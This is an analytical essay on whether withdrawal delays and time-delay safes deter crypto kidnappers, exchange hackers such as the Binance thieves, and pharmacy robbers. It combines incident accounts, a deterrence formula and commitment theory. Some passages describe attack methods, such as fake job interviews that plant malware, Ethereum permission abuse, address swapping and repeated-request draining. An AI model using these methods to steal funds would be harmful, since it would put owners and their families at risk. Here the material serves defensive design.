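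A separate public list kept by Jameson Lopp, co-founder of the bitcoin custody company Casa, also shows a roughly threefold increase in known attacks from 2023 to 2025, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in DSHR's *Wrench Attacks* (2026). These are counts rather than rates. When prices rise, more people are worth robbing, so the number of attacks could increase even if each person with a given fortune were no more likely to become a victim.

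All these counts miss many attacks. Victims may not report an attack because they fear retaliation, distrust the police, or cannot explain where their money came from. Police may also record an attack as an ordinary robbery. Reports also come in late, and CertiK raised its total for early 2025 from 37 to 39.

France shows how much this can distort the trend. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, CertiK's count of attacks there more than tripled, from 10 to 33, while the French interior minister's rose 71%, from 45 to 77. The minister's definition is broader, but CertiK's count rose from 22% of the official one to 43%, which suggests that more of the attacks were becoming public. Outside France, CertiK's count fell from 29 to 19. If CertiK had again counted only 22% as many French attacks as the minister, its worldwide total would have been about 36, down from 39 a year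 earlier. Attacks in France almost certainly increased, but the evidence for a worldwide increase in 2026 is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

CertiK recommends delays on large withdrawals, but its figures do not separate victims whose coins were behind a delay from those who could pay at once. The figures therefore cannot show whether delays prevent coercion, shorten it or make it worse. Finding out would require comparing similar owners with and without delays, which is difficult because most owners prefer not to disclose their coins or their delays.

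### Two days, four days, seven days

Home invasions, which may have become more common, are the kind of attack that a withdrawal delay seems most likely to prevent. According to CertiK, attackers broke into a couple's home in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, in March 2026, used violence to make them transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin, and then left. If the coins had been behind a 48-hour delay, the attackers would have had to leave without them or hold the couple for two days in a house where neighbours, relatives or employers might come looking.

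Kidnappers have held people for that long. In January 2025 a gang abducted David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, and his wife from their home in central France. Police rescued him after a manhunt that lasted about 48 hours, according to CertiK. In April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia seized a South Korean man on the road from Genting Highlands to Kuala Lumpur and held him for four days. A 48-hour delay would have ended at about the time of Balland's rescue and halfway through the Malaysian kidnapping, while a seven-day delay would have outlasted both.

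But police ended the first captivity and a ransom ended the second, so neither shows how long the kidnappers were willing to wait. A gang that expected to be paid on the seventh day might have tried to hold its victim for seven days. CertiK reports that attackers who control a victim take from a few hours to several days to extract the money.

A delay helps against a remote thief because the owner can cancel the withdrawal, but that power also creates a danger when the owner is robbed in person. A robber who forces someone to start a 48-hour withdrawal and then lets him go has to expect him to cancel it, so the robber has a reason to hold him until the coins move, or to kill him. If a colleague or a company can also cancel, holding the owner is not enough, and the robber has less to gain from waiting. CertiK therefore advises owners to combine delays with several signers in different places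 and an emergency freeze that does not depend on the threatened person alone.

One founder of a cryptocurrency project went further and moved his holdings into vaults at four institutions, each of which requires him to sign in person and wait seven days, according to the Bloomberg report that DSHR quotes. Withdrawing everything now takes him a month. Kidnappers would find it very hard to hold him that long while taking him to sign at four institutions. He did not want Bloomberg to print his name because he feared kidnappers would identify him, so the people he hopes to deter may not know about this protection.

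### When someone else pays

No withdrawal delay on the victim's account, however long, would have mattered in the French and Malaysian kidnappings, because the captors demanded ransom from people who could pay from other funds. In France, Balland's captors demanded €10 million in cryptocurrency, cut off one of his fingers and sent video evidence to his business associates. In Malaysia, the captors demanded 10 million USDT, a coin pegged to the dollar, from the victim's family, who reportedly paid 3 million. The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, according to CertiK.

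A gang can instead seize a relative and demand money from the owner. The delay stops him from paying at once, but he can borrow, sell something else or persuade the kidnappers to wait. Unlike an owner who has been kidnapped, he is also free to contact the police. CertiK warns that spouses, parents and children are often easier to find and less well protected than the owner. If wealthy owners become harder to rob directly, their families may face more of the risk, much as guards at one bank sent some robbers to neighbouring banks.

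CertiK suggests keeping a decoy wallet, with a small but plausible sum that the owner can surrender immediately, to give an attacker a reason to leave. This may satisfy a robber who knows little about the owner. It is more dangerous with attackers who have studied the owner's wealth, because a small sum may convince them that the rest is hidden. In October 2025, kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured Roman Novak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and his wife Anna in search of keys to $500 million. They killed the couple when the wallets held less than they expected.

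There is no sign that a withdrawal delay contributed to the Novaks' deaths, and paying does not guarantee safety. Two months later, in Vienna, attackers tortured 21-year-old Danylo Kuzmin until they had the passwords to two wallets, took about $200,000 and murdered him. Being unable to pay makes a victim safer only if the attacker believes it and has more to lose by harming the victim than by letting him go.

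## Does a delay deter a thief who can wait in safety?

A thief working by computer can wait out a delay at home, and he has little fear of arrest if his own government protects or employs him. The chance that someone will cancel the withdrawal deters such a thief only if he thinks it is so high that the attack isn't worth the effort. If the prize is very large, he would have to be almost certain of failure to be deterred.

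### The Binance theft

On the evening of 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the hot wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of it left in about 20 minutes.

The attackers spent weeks preparing. Binance's preliminary report, as described in Mediafax's *Binance explică cum s-a produs atacul cibernetic „extrem de sofisticat”* (2026), traces the attack to September, when someone posing as a project manager contacted one of the company's software engineers on a recruitment site. In the second of two fake job interviews, the engineer downloaded to his work computer a supposed test assignment that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to get into the systems of employees who managed the wallets. Nine days later they entered the system that authorises transactions.

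That system checks each withdrawal against the company's rules and then signs it with the hot wallet's keys, so anyone who controls it can move coins without stealing a key. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reports that the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs found signs of this in the pattern of transfers. The thieves emptied wallets on nine blockchains besides Ethereum with ordinary signed transfers, which suggests that Binance's own system was signing for them. The Ethereum theft alone could have looked as if someone had tricked Binance into granting a permission.

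At least 36 hours before the theft, they also began funding a new wallet through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from. On the day of the theft, they tested a first version of their wallet-emptying program on two wallets and the final version on a third.

The table combines the times in Crypto Valley Journal with details from Binance's report and The National (2026). The values for SOL and the last transfer are rough conversions at prices from around that time.

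| Time (UTC) | What left the hot wallets | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP | $296 million |
| Shortly after 20:10 | 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP | $90 million for the SOL |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin | $1.47 billion |
| About 20:20 | 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX, on the Tron blockchain | $613 million for the USDT |
| 20:24 | 167,464 ether and 63 other tokens, on Ethereum | $388 million for the ether |
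| About 23:05 | A second wave, on Avalanche and Polygon | Not published |
| 23:56 | The last 2,962 ether | $7 million |

TRM Labs put the total stolen at $6.36 billion, and Elliptic, another analytics firm, put it at $6.43 billion. TRM Labs attributes the theft with high confidence to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Chainalysis, also an analytics firm, suspects North Korea too, partly because the coins mixed with those stolen from the exchange Bitget in September, according to an earlier article in Crypto Valley Journal. The FBI has since blamed TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it, according to Basis Desk's *Austin Campbell Calls for 24-Hour Clock on Crypto Moves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report.

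If the attribution is right, nobody is likely to arrest these thieves. They also spent nine days inside Binance's systems before taking anything, although each day gave the company another chance to find them. One more day would hardly have deterred them unless it made discovery much more likely.

### How much did they lose to freezes?

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, according to *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, Finance.ua's summary of the company's report. Most of this was in stablecoins, which are dollar-pegged coins that their issuers can freeze. Tether, which issues USDT, froze about $1.57 billion, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze $800 million, according to The Block (2026).

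Freezing stolen coins makes them worthless to the thieves, even if Binance never gets them back. Some issuers and exchanges release frozen coins only on a court's order, and on 18 November Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, along with orders to hand over particular assets.

Nobody can generally freeze bitcoin or ether, so the result depends heavily on what the thieves take. After the Bitget theft, issuers froze only about $318,000 of $388 million, less than 0.1%, because most of the haul was in XRP and ether. Thieves can also swap coins that an issuer can freeze for coins that it cannot. Those who robbed Binance deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, an automated lending service, and borrowed ether worth about $44.6 million against it. If they never repay the loan, they will have given up about a quarter of the value in the swap. Aave then restricted the markets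 concerned.

A withdrawal delay would give defenders a similar chance to intervene before the coins leave, and it would work for bitcoin as well as stablecoins. Beyond what the issuers did afterwards, a delay could therefore have helped most with the $1.47 billion in bitcoin.

### When does expected interception deter?

The freezes left the thieves with about $3.5 billion, more than twice the previous record. Even if they had known in advance that they would lose 45%, they would have had good reason to go ahead.

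Suppose the operation cost the thieves $10 million and they had no fear of arrest. They would break even by keeping 0.16% of the $6.34 billion, so interception would deter them only if they expected to lose more than 99.8% of it. If they stole $15 million at the same cost, the theft would stop being worthwhile once they expected to lose a third of it.

By the formula for tolerable exposure, a 24-hour wait would make the $6.34 billion theft unprofitable only if the hazard rate of cancellation were at least 27% an hour. At 10% an hour, the rate in the earlier vault example, the thieves' expected take would still be about $575 million.

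A company that watches its wallets closely should do much better than 27%. Binance received an internal alert within about 15 minutes of the first transfers. But the formula assumes that defenders are as likely to notice the theft in the twentieth hour as in the first, and this may be badly wrong. Thieves who have spent days inside a company may have disabled its alarms or made their requests look routine. If there is a 2% chance that they have hidden the withdrawal completely, no delay can reduce their chance of success below 2%. That chance is worth about $127 million, so a longer delay would not deter them, and a second, independent alarm would be more effective.

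Thieves' expectations also depend on what happened to earlier thieves. Those who robbed Bitget in September kept more than 99.9% of what they took. If the same group robbed Binance, as the mixing of the coins suggests, it had little reason to expect that much of the stolen money would be intercepted. Binance also had no delay on large transfers, so the case cannot show whether one would have deterred the group.

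### What would a 24-hour hold have changed?

Four days after the theft, Austin Campbell, founder of Zero Knowledge Group, proposed on a podcast that anyone moving $1 billion or more in cryptocurrency should have to wait 24 hours. Basis Desk reports that he compared the delay to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too fast.

Less than four hours passed between the first transfer and the last, and staff were already investigating at about the time the bitcoin left. A one-day delay would have given them almost 24 hours to cancel the bitcoin transfer.

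The $1 billion threshold is a bigger problem. The rule would have applied to the bitcoin if it treated the 18,270 coins as a single transfer. It might also have applied to the Ethereum transaction if it added up the value of the 64 tokens. The XRP and the USDT on Tron would have gone through without a delay. Thieves who knew the rule could have divided everything into seven transfers of about $900 million each and avoided the wait.

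The obvious fix is to total everything that leaves an exchange in a day across all blockchains. The thieves could then have taken at most $1 billion before the hold began, which would have cut Binance's loss by at least 84%. This change might not have deterred them, since $1 billion is still an enormous return for a few weeks' work.

A daily limit would also have delayed Binance's customers. When withdrawals reopened on 1 November, the exchange paid out $4.65 billion in nine and a half hours, according to The Block. At that rate, customers would have used up a $1 billion daily limit in about two hours, and everyone else would have waited until the next day. This rush was unusual, coming after three days without withdrawals. But customers most need reassurance that they can get their money at such times, and a sudden 24-hour hold could frighten more of them into trying to leave. If the rule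 exempted customers' withdrawals, thieves inside the signing system could try to disguise theirs as thousands of ordinary ones.

An exchange can avoid some of this conflict by delaying transfers into the hot wallet instead of payments out of it. Customers are then paid at once from whatever is there, and thieves who empty it have to wait a day for more. The most they can take quickly is the balance in the hot wallet. Binance already kept only a small share of its holdings there, but the exchange was so large that losing about 4.4% of its holdings was the biggest theft in the industry's history. Binance has announced tighter controls on staff devices, signing and unusual behaviour, but Basis Desk reports that it has not introduced a delay or a firm cap on large transfers.

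### Where does the delay have to apply?

Binance suspended withdrawals during the attack, but this did not stop every transfer, because an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 lets an account authorise a program to act on its behalf. According to Finance.ua, the thieves used Binance's signing service to send 50 transactions that gave their own program this permission. Once the permissions were on the ledger, the program could move the tokens without going through Binance's withdrawal system. Binance had to work out a special procedure for revoking the permissions and send further transactions to carry it out.

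A delay enforced in the wrong place would have failed in the same way. Binance's withdrawal lock did not stop these thieves because it covers only customers' accounts. A rule inside the signing system is better, but these thieves controlled that system and might have switched the rule off. The delay has to be enforced somewhere the attacker does not control even after breaking in, such as a separate device that holds the keys and keeps its own clock, or the ledger itself.

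The delay also has to cover more than payments. Giving a program permission to spend from a wallet moves no money, so a rule that applies only to billion-dollar transfers would let it through, and the program could then empty the wallet in smaller amounts. Gemini's seven-day wait before a customer can switch off its protection follows the same principle, that anything that lets someone avoid the delay must itself be delayed. On Ethereum, an exchange could keep its reserves in a contract, a program on the ledger that holds coins and releases them only under set conditions. The contract would have to delay new permissions and changes to its own rules as well as withdrawals.

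The theft from Bybit in February 2025 shows that keeping coins offline is not enough to prevent theft. Attackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from one of the exchange's cold wallets after compromising the software of a supplier, SafeWallet, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The failure was in how the transfer was approved, and the contract that held the coins had no bug. A 24-hour delay on the ledger would have given Bybit time to recheck the transfer after approving it. That would have helped only if somebody used different software for the check, since SafeWallet's might have kept showing a harmless transaction.

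### When the delay works but the defenders are slow

In the days after the Binance theft, a delay did stop some withdrawals at Sovryn, a lending and trading service on the Rootstock blockchain. Its security system, Perimeter, delays certain withdrawals by 24 hours. During an attack on 31 October, the team used that time to identify and block two accounts with seven pending withdrawals, according to Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* (2026), which cites Sovryn's official report. The withdrawals totalled 66,134 XUSD, a token used on the service.

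This is a real but small success. Three other transactions in the same attack took out a net 604,575 XUSD, about nine times as much, and some of another token. The next day an attacker took a further 541,456 XUSD from a trading pool. The delay evidently did not cover every way of withdrawing funds, or failed on some of them. It also did not deter the attackers, who requested the seven withdrawals anyway. They may not have known about the wait, or may have thought that they had nothing to lose by requesting the money and that it might work. Sovryn has not established whether the same people carried out both attacks.

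The delay at Sovryn was useful because the team acted before it ended. The ICON Foundation, which supports another blockchain, was slower to stop a theft. It reported that its monitoring flagged the problem within minutes but staff failed to contain it fully. It believes the thief converted some of the coins and withdrew them as ether in the hours after the affected contract was paused and before the whole network was halted.

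An attacker created unbacked USR, a dollar-pegged token issued by Resolv, and sold it for about 11,400 ether, worth roughly $24 million. The team needed about three hours to pause the system, largely because several people had to sign the order, according to Four Pillars' *reflections on the resolv protocol exploit*. A 24-hour delay would have left them about 21 hours to spare, but a one-hour delay would have been too short.

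Requiring several signatures to pay money out makes sense, because a thief then has to deceive or rob several people, but requiring several to stop a payment mainly helps the thief. A safer arrangement lets any one signer pause a withdrawal and requires several to release it. A dishonest signer could then delay the business's payments, but could not take the money.

### How patient thieves can get around a vault

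A patient thief can try to make a vault's owner approve the theft, overlook it, or grow tired of cancelling withdrawals.

A thief can infect the owner's everyday computer, wait for a withdrawal, and replace the destination address with his own. The owner ignores the alert because he has just requested a withdrawal. OP_VAULT would allow this trick because it lets the owner choose the destination when he withdraws. If the destination is fixed at deposit, the thief has no address to replace during the withdrawal. Where the owner can choose the destination, the alert should go to a separate device and show the amount and the full address, so that he can compare them with what he intended.

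A thief can also send a false alarm, telling the owner that someone is emptying the vault and that the coins must be moved quickly to a "safe" address, which the thief controls. The best defence is to choose the recovery address in advance and make it the only place a cancelled withdrawal can go, so that an owner who panics doesn't lose the coins. If the thief tries to block alerts instead, a monitor that sends a routine message every day helps, because a missing message warns the owner that someone may be blocking them.

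**Taking small sums.** Suppose a thief has the key that starts withdrawals from a €1 million vault with a 48-hour delay. He requests €500 a day, hoping the owner will mistake each request for an ordinary payment. The delay postpones the first €500 by two days but doesn't reduce the amount he receives each day after that. If the owner has a 2% chance of noticing each withdrawal, the thief can expect 49 to succeed before one fails, worth €24,500 in total.

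Lengthening the delay to a week would not change that total unless the owner also checked more carefully. Checking every payment against his own records once a month would limit the loss to about €15,000, and checking weekly would limit it to about €3,500. A cap on total withdrawals also helps, though a thief who stays below it can still take money until someone notices. If the owner finds even one payment he did not make, however small, he should treat the key as stolen and move everything.

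The thief can also request the whole €1 million again and again, and the owner has to cancel every request within 48 hours to keep the money. If the owner has a 1% chance of missing each request, because he is ill, travelling or without a signal, the thief has a 63% chance of getting the money within 100 attempts.

An owner who stops 99% of attempts may not deter a thief who can wait in safety. A 1% chance at €1 million is worth €10,000, and another request costs only a transaction fee, so the thief has no reason to give up while the stolen key still works.

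Whether a thief with the key can try again depends on how the vault handles a cancellation. If the coins return to the same vault, as in one version that Bartoletti and colleagues describe, he can start again at once. If they go to the recovery wallet, as in the design by Swambo and colleagues, he gets only one attempt, but the owner has to fetch keys from several places before using the money again. As a compromise, the owner could use the recovery key to replace the stolen key while the coins stay in the vault.

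A thief who has stolen only the cancelling key can block every withdrawal and demand money to stop. An owner who cannot reach €1 million might well pay €50,000. To prevent this, the vault can accept a better-protected key whose withdrawals the ordinary cancelling key cannot block. But a thief who stole the better-protected key could then make a withdrawal that the owner could not cancel with the ordinary one.

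## How long should the delay be, and what makes it believable?

A longer delay deters more attackers but also makes honest users wait longer, and it does not deter an attacker who doesn't believe in it. The delays in use range from a few minutes to seven days. The organisations that chose them have explained why they wanted a delay but do not seem to have published any calculation of how long it should be.

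### Where the lengths in use come from

The table lists the main delay lengths and the reasons reported for each. Coinbase and Xapo Bank have both offered customers a bitcoin vault with a 48-hour delay.

| Delay | Length | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario pharmacy safes | At least 5 minutes | The minimum in other provinces, and a police estimate of how long robberies last |
| Hold-up locks in the 1980s | 4 to 30 minutes, usually 15 | None given |
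| Coinbase vault | 48 hours | Time for the customer to cancel |
| Xapo Bank vault | 48 hours | Time to cancel after the theft of a device or a threat |
| Binance withdrawal lock | 1 to 7 days | The customer's own choice |
| Gemini's wait for new addresses | 7 days | None given |

The five-minute minimum is the best documented. When Ontario was considering its rule, the Ontario Pharmacists Association reported that five minutes was already the minimum in the provinces that required the safes, and cited the police estimate that an average robbery takes less than two minutes. But that estimate is for robberies in which the drugs can be taken at once, so it doesn't show how long robbers would wait for a locked safe. It would also justify a three-minute delay about as well as a five-minute one. The usual 15-minute delay on older locks may have been long enough for police to reach most shops, though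 the published summary of Dunckel's article doesn't explain why that length was used.

Coinbase presented its 48-hour delay as a window for cancelling a withdrawal. Xapo Bank's *Why is there a 48-hour delay?* gives the same purpose and also mentions coercion. Two days is probably enough for someone who checks their phone every day. But a company whose staff go home at 5 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday may leave its account unwatched for 64 hours, so a thief who started a withdrawal on Friday evening could have the coins by Sunday evening. For coercion, the right delay depends on how long a gang will hold its victim, and there is no reason to expect that to be 48 hours too.

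Binance built its withdrawal lock partly in response to withdrawals that customers may have made under duress, according to CMC Crypto News' *Binance Launches Withdrawal Lock To Counter Wrench Attacks* (2026). Such cases might show how long attackers will stay with a victim. But Binance lets customers choose the lock's length, with a default of two days, according to DivineBNB, a user of its site, in *CRYPTO THEFT*.

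### A procedure for choosing a length

The formula for tolerable exposure can replace these round numbers with an estimate, though a rough one. Someone choosing a delay could proceed as follows:

1. Name the attacker. A robber at a counter, a gang with a hiding place and a thief with a stolen password need separate estimates.
2. Estimate the prize V, the loss from arrest D and the cost of mounting the attack c, all as the attacker would see them.
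3. Estimate the hazard rate h that he expects. A fast police response counts here only if he knows about it.
4. Calculate his tolerable exposure, (1/h) ln((V + D)/(D + c)), for pessimistic values as well as likely ones.
5. Compare what a delay of that length would cost honest users with the cost of keeping less behind it or raising the hazard rate.

Suppose a pharmacy keeps narcotics that a robber could sell for $12,000. He regards arrest as a loss of $60,000, spends nothing on preparation and expects a hazard rate of 2% a minute. His tolerable exposure is 50 × ln(72,000/60,000), or 9.1 minutes, so the legal minimum of five minutes would not deter him. The pharmacy could lengthen the delay to ten minutes, or it could halve its stock, which would reduce his tolerable exposure to 4.8 minutes and make the five-minute delay just long enough.

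If the pharmacy fills 30 narcotic prescriptions a day, a ten-minute delay adds at most five minutes to each, or two and a half hours of waiting in total. With half the stock, the pharmacy needs more frequent deliveries and will sometimes run out. If a second visit takes a patient an hour, the smaller stock is less trouble for patients than the delay as long as fewer than two or three of them a day have to come back. But a patient in severe pain who goes a night without medicine suffers much more than an hour's inconvenience.

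Both solutions have little margin for error, as the table shows.

| Robber | Tolerable exposure, full stock | Tolerable exposure, half the stock |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.1 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Expects a hazard rate of only 1% a minute | 18.2 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Values the drugs at three times their street price | 23.5 minutes | 13.1 minutes |

A pharmacy that adopted both measures would narrowly deter the robber who expects a hazard rate of 1%. It would still not deter the one who values the drugs at three times their street price, perhaps because he is in withdrawal. A smaller stock also limits the loss if a robber comes anyway, and it doesn't prolong the robbery. But the extra deliveries it requires give thieves more chances to attack the driver.

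Where a company fixes the length of the delay, the owner can choose only how much to keep behind it. Rearranging the formula gives the largest sum that a delay of length T protects:

V = (D + c)e^(hT) − D

The kidnappers in the earlier example would regard arrest as a loss of €300,000, have spent €20,000 and expect a 1% chance of discovery per hour. A 48-hour delay would protect about €217,000 from them, and a seven-day delay about €1.4 million. Dividing €1 million among five accounts, each with a 48-hour delay, would not deter this gang if they could make the owner start all five withdrawals at once, because the delays would run at the same time.

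### Why it can help to be unable to yield

These calculations assume that the attacker believes the delay is real. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why a person can gain by giving up the power to yield, and what the other side must know for this to work.

In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The seller therefore has no reason to believe the buyer if he says he won't pay more than $16,000. So the buyer makes a binding bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

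A pharmacist would rather hand over the drugs than be shot, and the robber knows it, so a promise to refuse would not deter him. A time-delay lock takes the decision away from her. Schelling gives bank time locks as an example, along with trucks with signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". The secret ballot works the same way, since nobody gains by threatening a voter who can't prove how he voted.

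Schelling stressed that the other side has to learn of the commitment in time. A robber who discovers the lock only after drawing a gun has already taken much of the risk, and both he and the pharmacist are worse off than if he had known. A delay is also a weaker commitment than the bet, because the pharmacist can open the safe after five minutes. The robber has to believe that she cannot open it sooner and that the wait is longer than he can risk staying.

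This complicates Dunckel's advice that staff should give no clue to the length of the delay. Secrecy makes it harder to plan a robbery around the opening window, and a robber who guesses that the delay is half an hour may stay away from a safe that opens in ten minutes. But another may guess two minutes and go ahead. If the delay is long enough to deter most robbers, the safe's owner probably gains by announcing at least a minimum.

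### How an override undoes the commitment

The seller in Schelling's example can find the person who holds the bet and offer a small payment to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave that person with nothing. The bet then only moves the bargaining to that person, who may be harder to reach or less willing to give in.

If head office can override the delay, a robber can make the pharmacist telephone and ask for the safe to be opened early. The person who answers is in no danger but would surely release the drugs to save a colleague. Schelling suggested that a buyer could make bets with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. Similarly, an override that requires several people in different places is harder to exploit, but it is slower in a real emergency.

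A robber may hurt staff in the hope of obtaining an override, even if nobody would use it under threat. Schelling observed that visible loopholes weaken a threat, and they also weaken a claim that staff cannot open the safe early. The owner therefore has to weigh the emergencies in which an override would help against the robberies it would encourage.

Some ways around the delay are less useful to an attacker. Switching off Gemini's protection takes seven days, so an attacker gains nothing by demanding it. A recovery key that can send coins only to an address chosen in advance lets the owner move them immediately without letting a robber take them.

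The power to cancel a pending withdrawal causes a different problem, because the victim can't guarantee that he won't use it, even if he intends to let the money go. Schelling noted a similar problem in kidnapping, where a kidnapper and the victim he would like to release may find no way to guarantee the victim's silence.

### Can the attacker check?

Signs are the simplest way to announce a delay. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing doubts that signs do much alone, and advises that locking up drugs works best if robbers believe that staff cannot get to the drugs. A sign is weak evidence of that, because a pharmacy with an ordinary cupboard could display the same one.

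Ontario's rule makes the sign more credible because the robber doesn't have to trust the pharmacist. Every community pharmacy must have the safe, and the regulator bans override codes and keys and may send staff on unannounced visits. In Alberta, Detective Green also expected the safes to deter robbers once every pharmacy had one and the public knew it, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy. When all of Ontario's pharmacies had reported using the safes, the regulator and the province's police chiefs called this a signal to all would-be thieves, according to Oakville News' *Ontario community pharmacies implement time-delayed safes as robberies spike* (2024).

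Some of those reports were false. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* describes investigations that found override codes in use, delays shorter than five minutes and, in some cases, no time-delay safe. Some managers had falsely declared they had installed one. The college required managers to take remedial training, appear for an oral caution or both. It did not publish the number of violations, so they may be rare. But the ban deters robbers only while they think pharmacies obey it, and a former employee would know whether his pharmacy did.

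A pharmacist facing a gun cannot prove that no override exists. She can enter the code and show that the safe stays shut, but it would also stay shut if she were hiding a second code. A company that enforces a withdrawal delay has the same problem. Binance says that its customer service staff cannot lift its withdrawal lock, but the lock is an internal policy, according to CMC Crypto News, so an attacker has to rely on the company's claim.

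Binance customers can show an attacker the screen that says when their withdrawal lock ends. According to DivineBNB, that screen includes an early-unlock button if the customer has allowed early unlocking. If the button is missing, the victim probably can't end the lock early. This helps only if the attacker knows what the screen should look like. News reports disagree over whether early unlocking is part of the standard setting, and an attacker who has read that it is may assume the victim is hiding something.

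A delay on the blockchain can be easier to check. If the owner reveals the script that controls his coins, an attacker can see that every way of spending them requires either a wait or a key kept elsewhere. Few home invaders are likely to read Bitcoin scripts, but a gang that has spent weeks studying its target might. Vaults that depend on deleted keys can't be checked this way, because the ledger doesn't show whether the keys were deleted.

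### Advertising the delay without advertising the money

Announcing a delay reveals that the owner has something to protect. For a pharmacy this reveals little, because people already know that pharmacies stock drugs. According to the Ontario College of Pharmacists, Ontario requires the safe and signs even in pharmacies that keep no narcotics, so a sign doesn't show whether a pharmacy has any. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also suggests limiting what staff disclose about drugs over the telephone, because a robber can use the information to decide whether a pharmacy is worth the risk. It acknowledges that honest patients may then prefer a pharmacy that answers their questions.

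Publicizing a delay is riskier for a private owner of cryptocurrency. Suppose gangs that already know about him have a 2% chance of attacking in a given year, and that news of his delay would halve that chance. The announcement makes him safer only if it adds less than one percentage point of risk by attracting other gangs. That may be true of a famous investor whose wealth is already public, but not of someone whose neighbours don't know he owns bitcoin.

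An exchange can advertise a withdrawal delay on behalf of its customers without naming any of them. This would work best if the delay applied to everyone who did not opt out, because an attacker would then expect it whichever customer he chose. Because Binance's lock is optional, an attacker who has read about it still has good reason to think a particular victim can pay at once.

### What the wait costs honest users

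Staff can often do something useful during a short wait. Antony Henen, who manages an independent pharmacy in Markham, Ontario, tells patients that their narcotics will take at least five minutes, and he prepares the prescription in the meantime. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Effectively Integrating a Time-Delayed Safe into Your Pharmacy's Workflow* reports that this has had little effect on waiting times. The College is defending its own rule and has reason to choose a satisfied pharmacist, but the practice is plausible for a five-minute delay.

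Longer delays disrupt ordinary work more. In *Wags CII Safe*, an anonymous online discussion about the time-delay safes at the American pharmacy chain Walgreens, one participant asked how staff could fill prescriptions on time if they had to wait ten minutes to reach the drug. Another believed that stores could keep the most frequently dispensed narcotics in an ordinary safe. Exempting those drugs would eliminate much of the waiting, but it would also give a robber something to take immediately.

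Staff may also leave the safe open. Green had seen this in a number of pharmacies, and remarked that an open safe is "not a safe anymore". A longer delay makes this more tempting, because staff have to wait longer each time they reopen the safe.

Leaving the safe open can cancel the delay's deterrent effect. Suppose the robber in the pharmacy example plans to stay for two minutes, taking the drugs if the safe is open and leaving if it is shut. At a hazard rate of 2% a minute, he has about a 4% chance of arrest, which gives him an expected loss of $2,350. If the safe is open and he escapes, he gains $12,000. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if he thinks the chance of finding the safe open is more than about one in five, however long the delay is. If the safe held half as much stock, that chance would have to exceed two in five.

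Cryptocurrency owners can also lose money if prices fall during the delay. If bitcoin drops 10% in 48 hours, someone who wanted to sell €50,000 worth at the start loses €5,000. The price could just as well rise, so the average loss is much smaller, but an owner who has to repay a debt that week can't rely on the average. Coinbase reduces this risk by letting customers trade during the delay, and so does Binance, according to Traders Union.

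Trading doesn't help an owner who needs the money elsewhere, perhaps to pay for urgent medical treatment or because he no longer trusts the exchange. Owners can limit this risk by keeping enough for likely emergencies somewhere without a delay. If the delay applies only to new addresses, they can also approve addresses early, so that the wait is over before they need the money. TechStory reported that when Coinbase introduced a 48-hour delay in June 2022, one user urged everyone to approve their addresses straight away.

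### Why Casa decided against timelocks

Some clients of the bitcoin custody company Casa asked for timelocks as a defence against coercion. Casa agreed that timelocks would add security, but explained some time before November 2021 why it had not implemented them. Its clients instead typically use five keys, any three of which can move the coins. Casa holds one key, and the clients keep the others in different places.

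Casa's main objection was that a lock also stops the owner from responding to a theft. If a client loses a device or suspects someone has copied its key, Casa's system lets him move the coins to a new set of keys. A timelock on all five keys would force him to leave the coins where they were and hope the thief did not get two more keys before the lock ended.

*OP CAT use cases series 3 vaults* (2024) describes a design in which the owner, as in other vaults, can use a recovery key to rescue the coins without waiting if another key is stolen. But if the recovery key can send coins to any address, it also lets the owner bypass the delay under duress, and a kidnapper who knows about it will demand it. The owner therefore has to keep the recovery key far away or restrict it to an address chosen in advance. Bitcoin does not yet support the rules this design requires.

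Casa's other objections were about complexity. A Bitcoin timelock applies to a whole set of spending conditions, not to an individual key, so giving different keys different locks requires a long script with many branches. Long scripts raise transaction fees, and an unusual one can reveal which coins belong to the same owner. Casa considered requiring fewer keys as time passed, in case a client lost some during the lock. Taken too far, this would eventually let a single key move everything, perhaps the one on the client's phone or the one Casa holds.

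Casa expected Taproot, an upgrade that took effect in November 2021, to solve most of the fee and privacy problems, because it lets owners reveal only the branch of the script they use. But Casa did not expect it to simplify recovery. Casa gives each client a single document for recovering their coins if the company disappears. If every new address had its own timelock, clients would need new recovery data for each one, and Casa doubted that any easy-to-use software would accept that data. Clients who had chosen Casa to avoid depending on any company would then depend on Casa's software.

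Exchanges such as Binance and banks such as Xapo avoid these problems by enforcing the delay on their own computers. Their customers need no special scripts and pay no extra fees, but they have to trust the company to hold their coins and follow its own rules.

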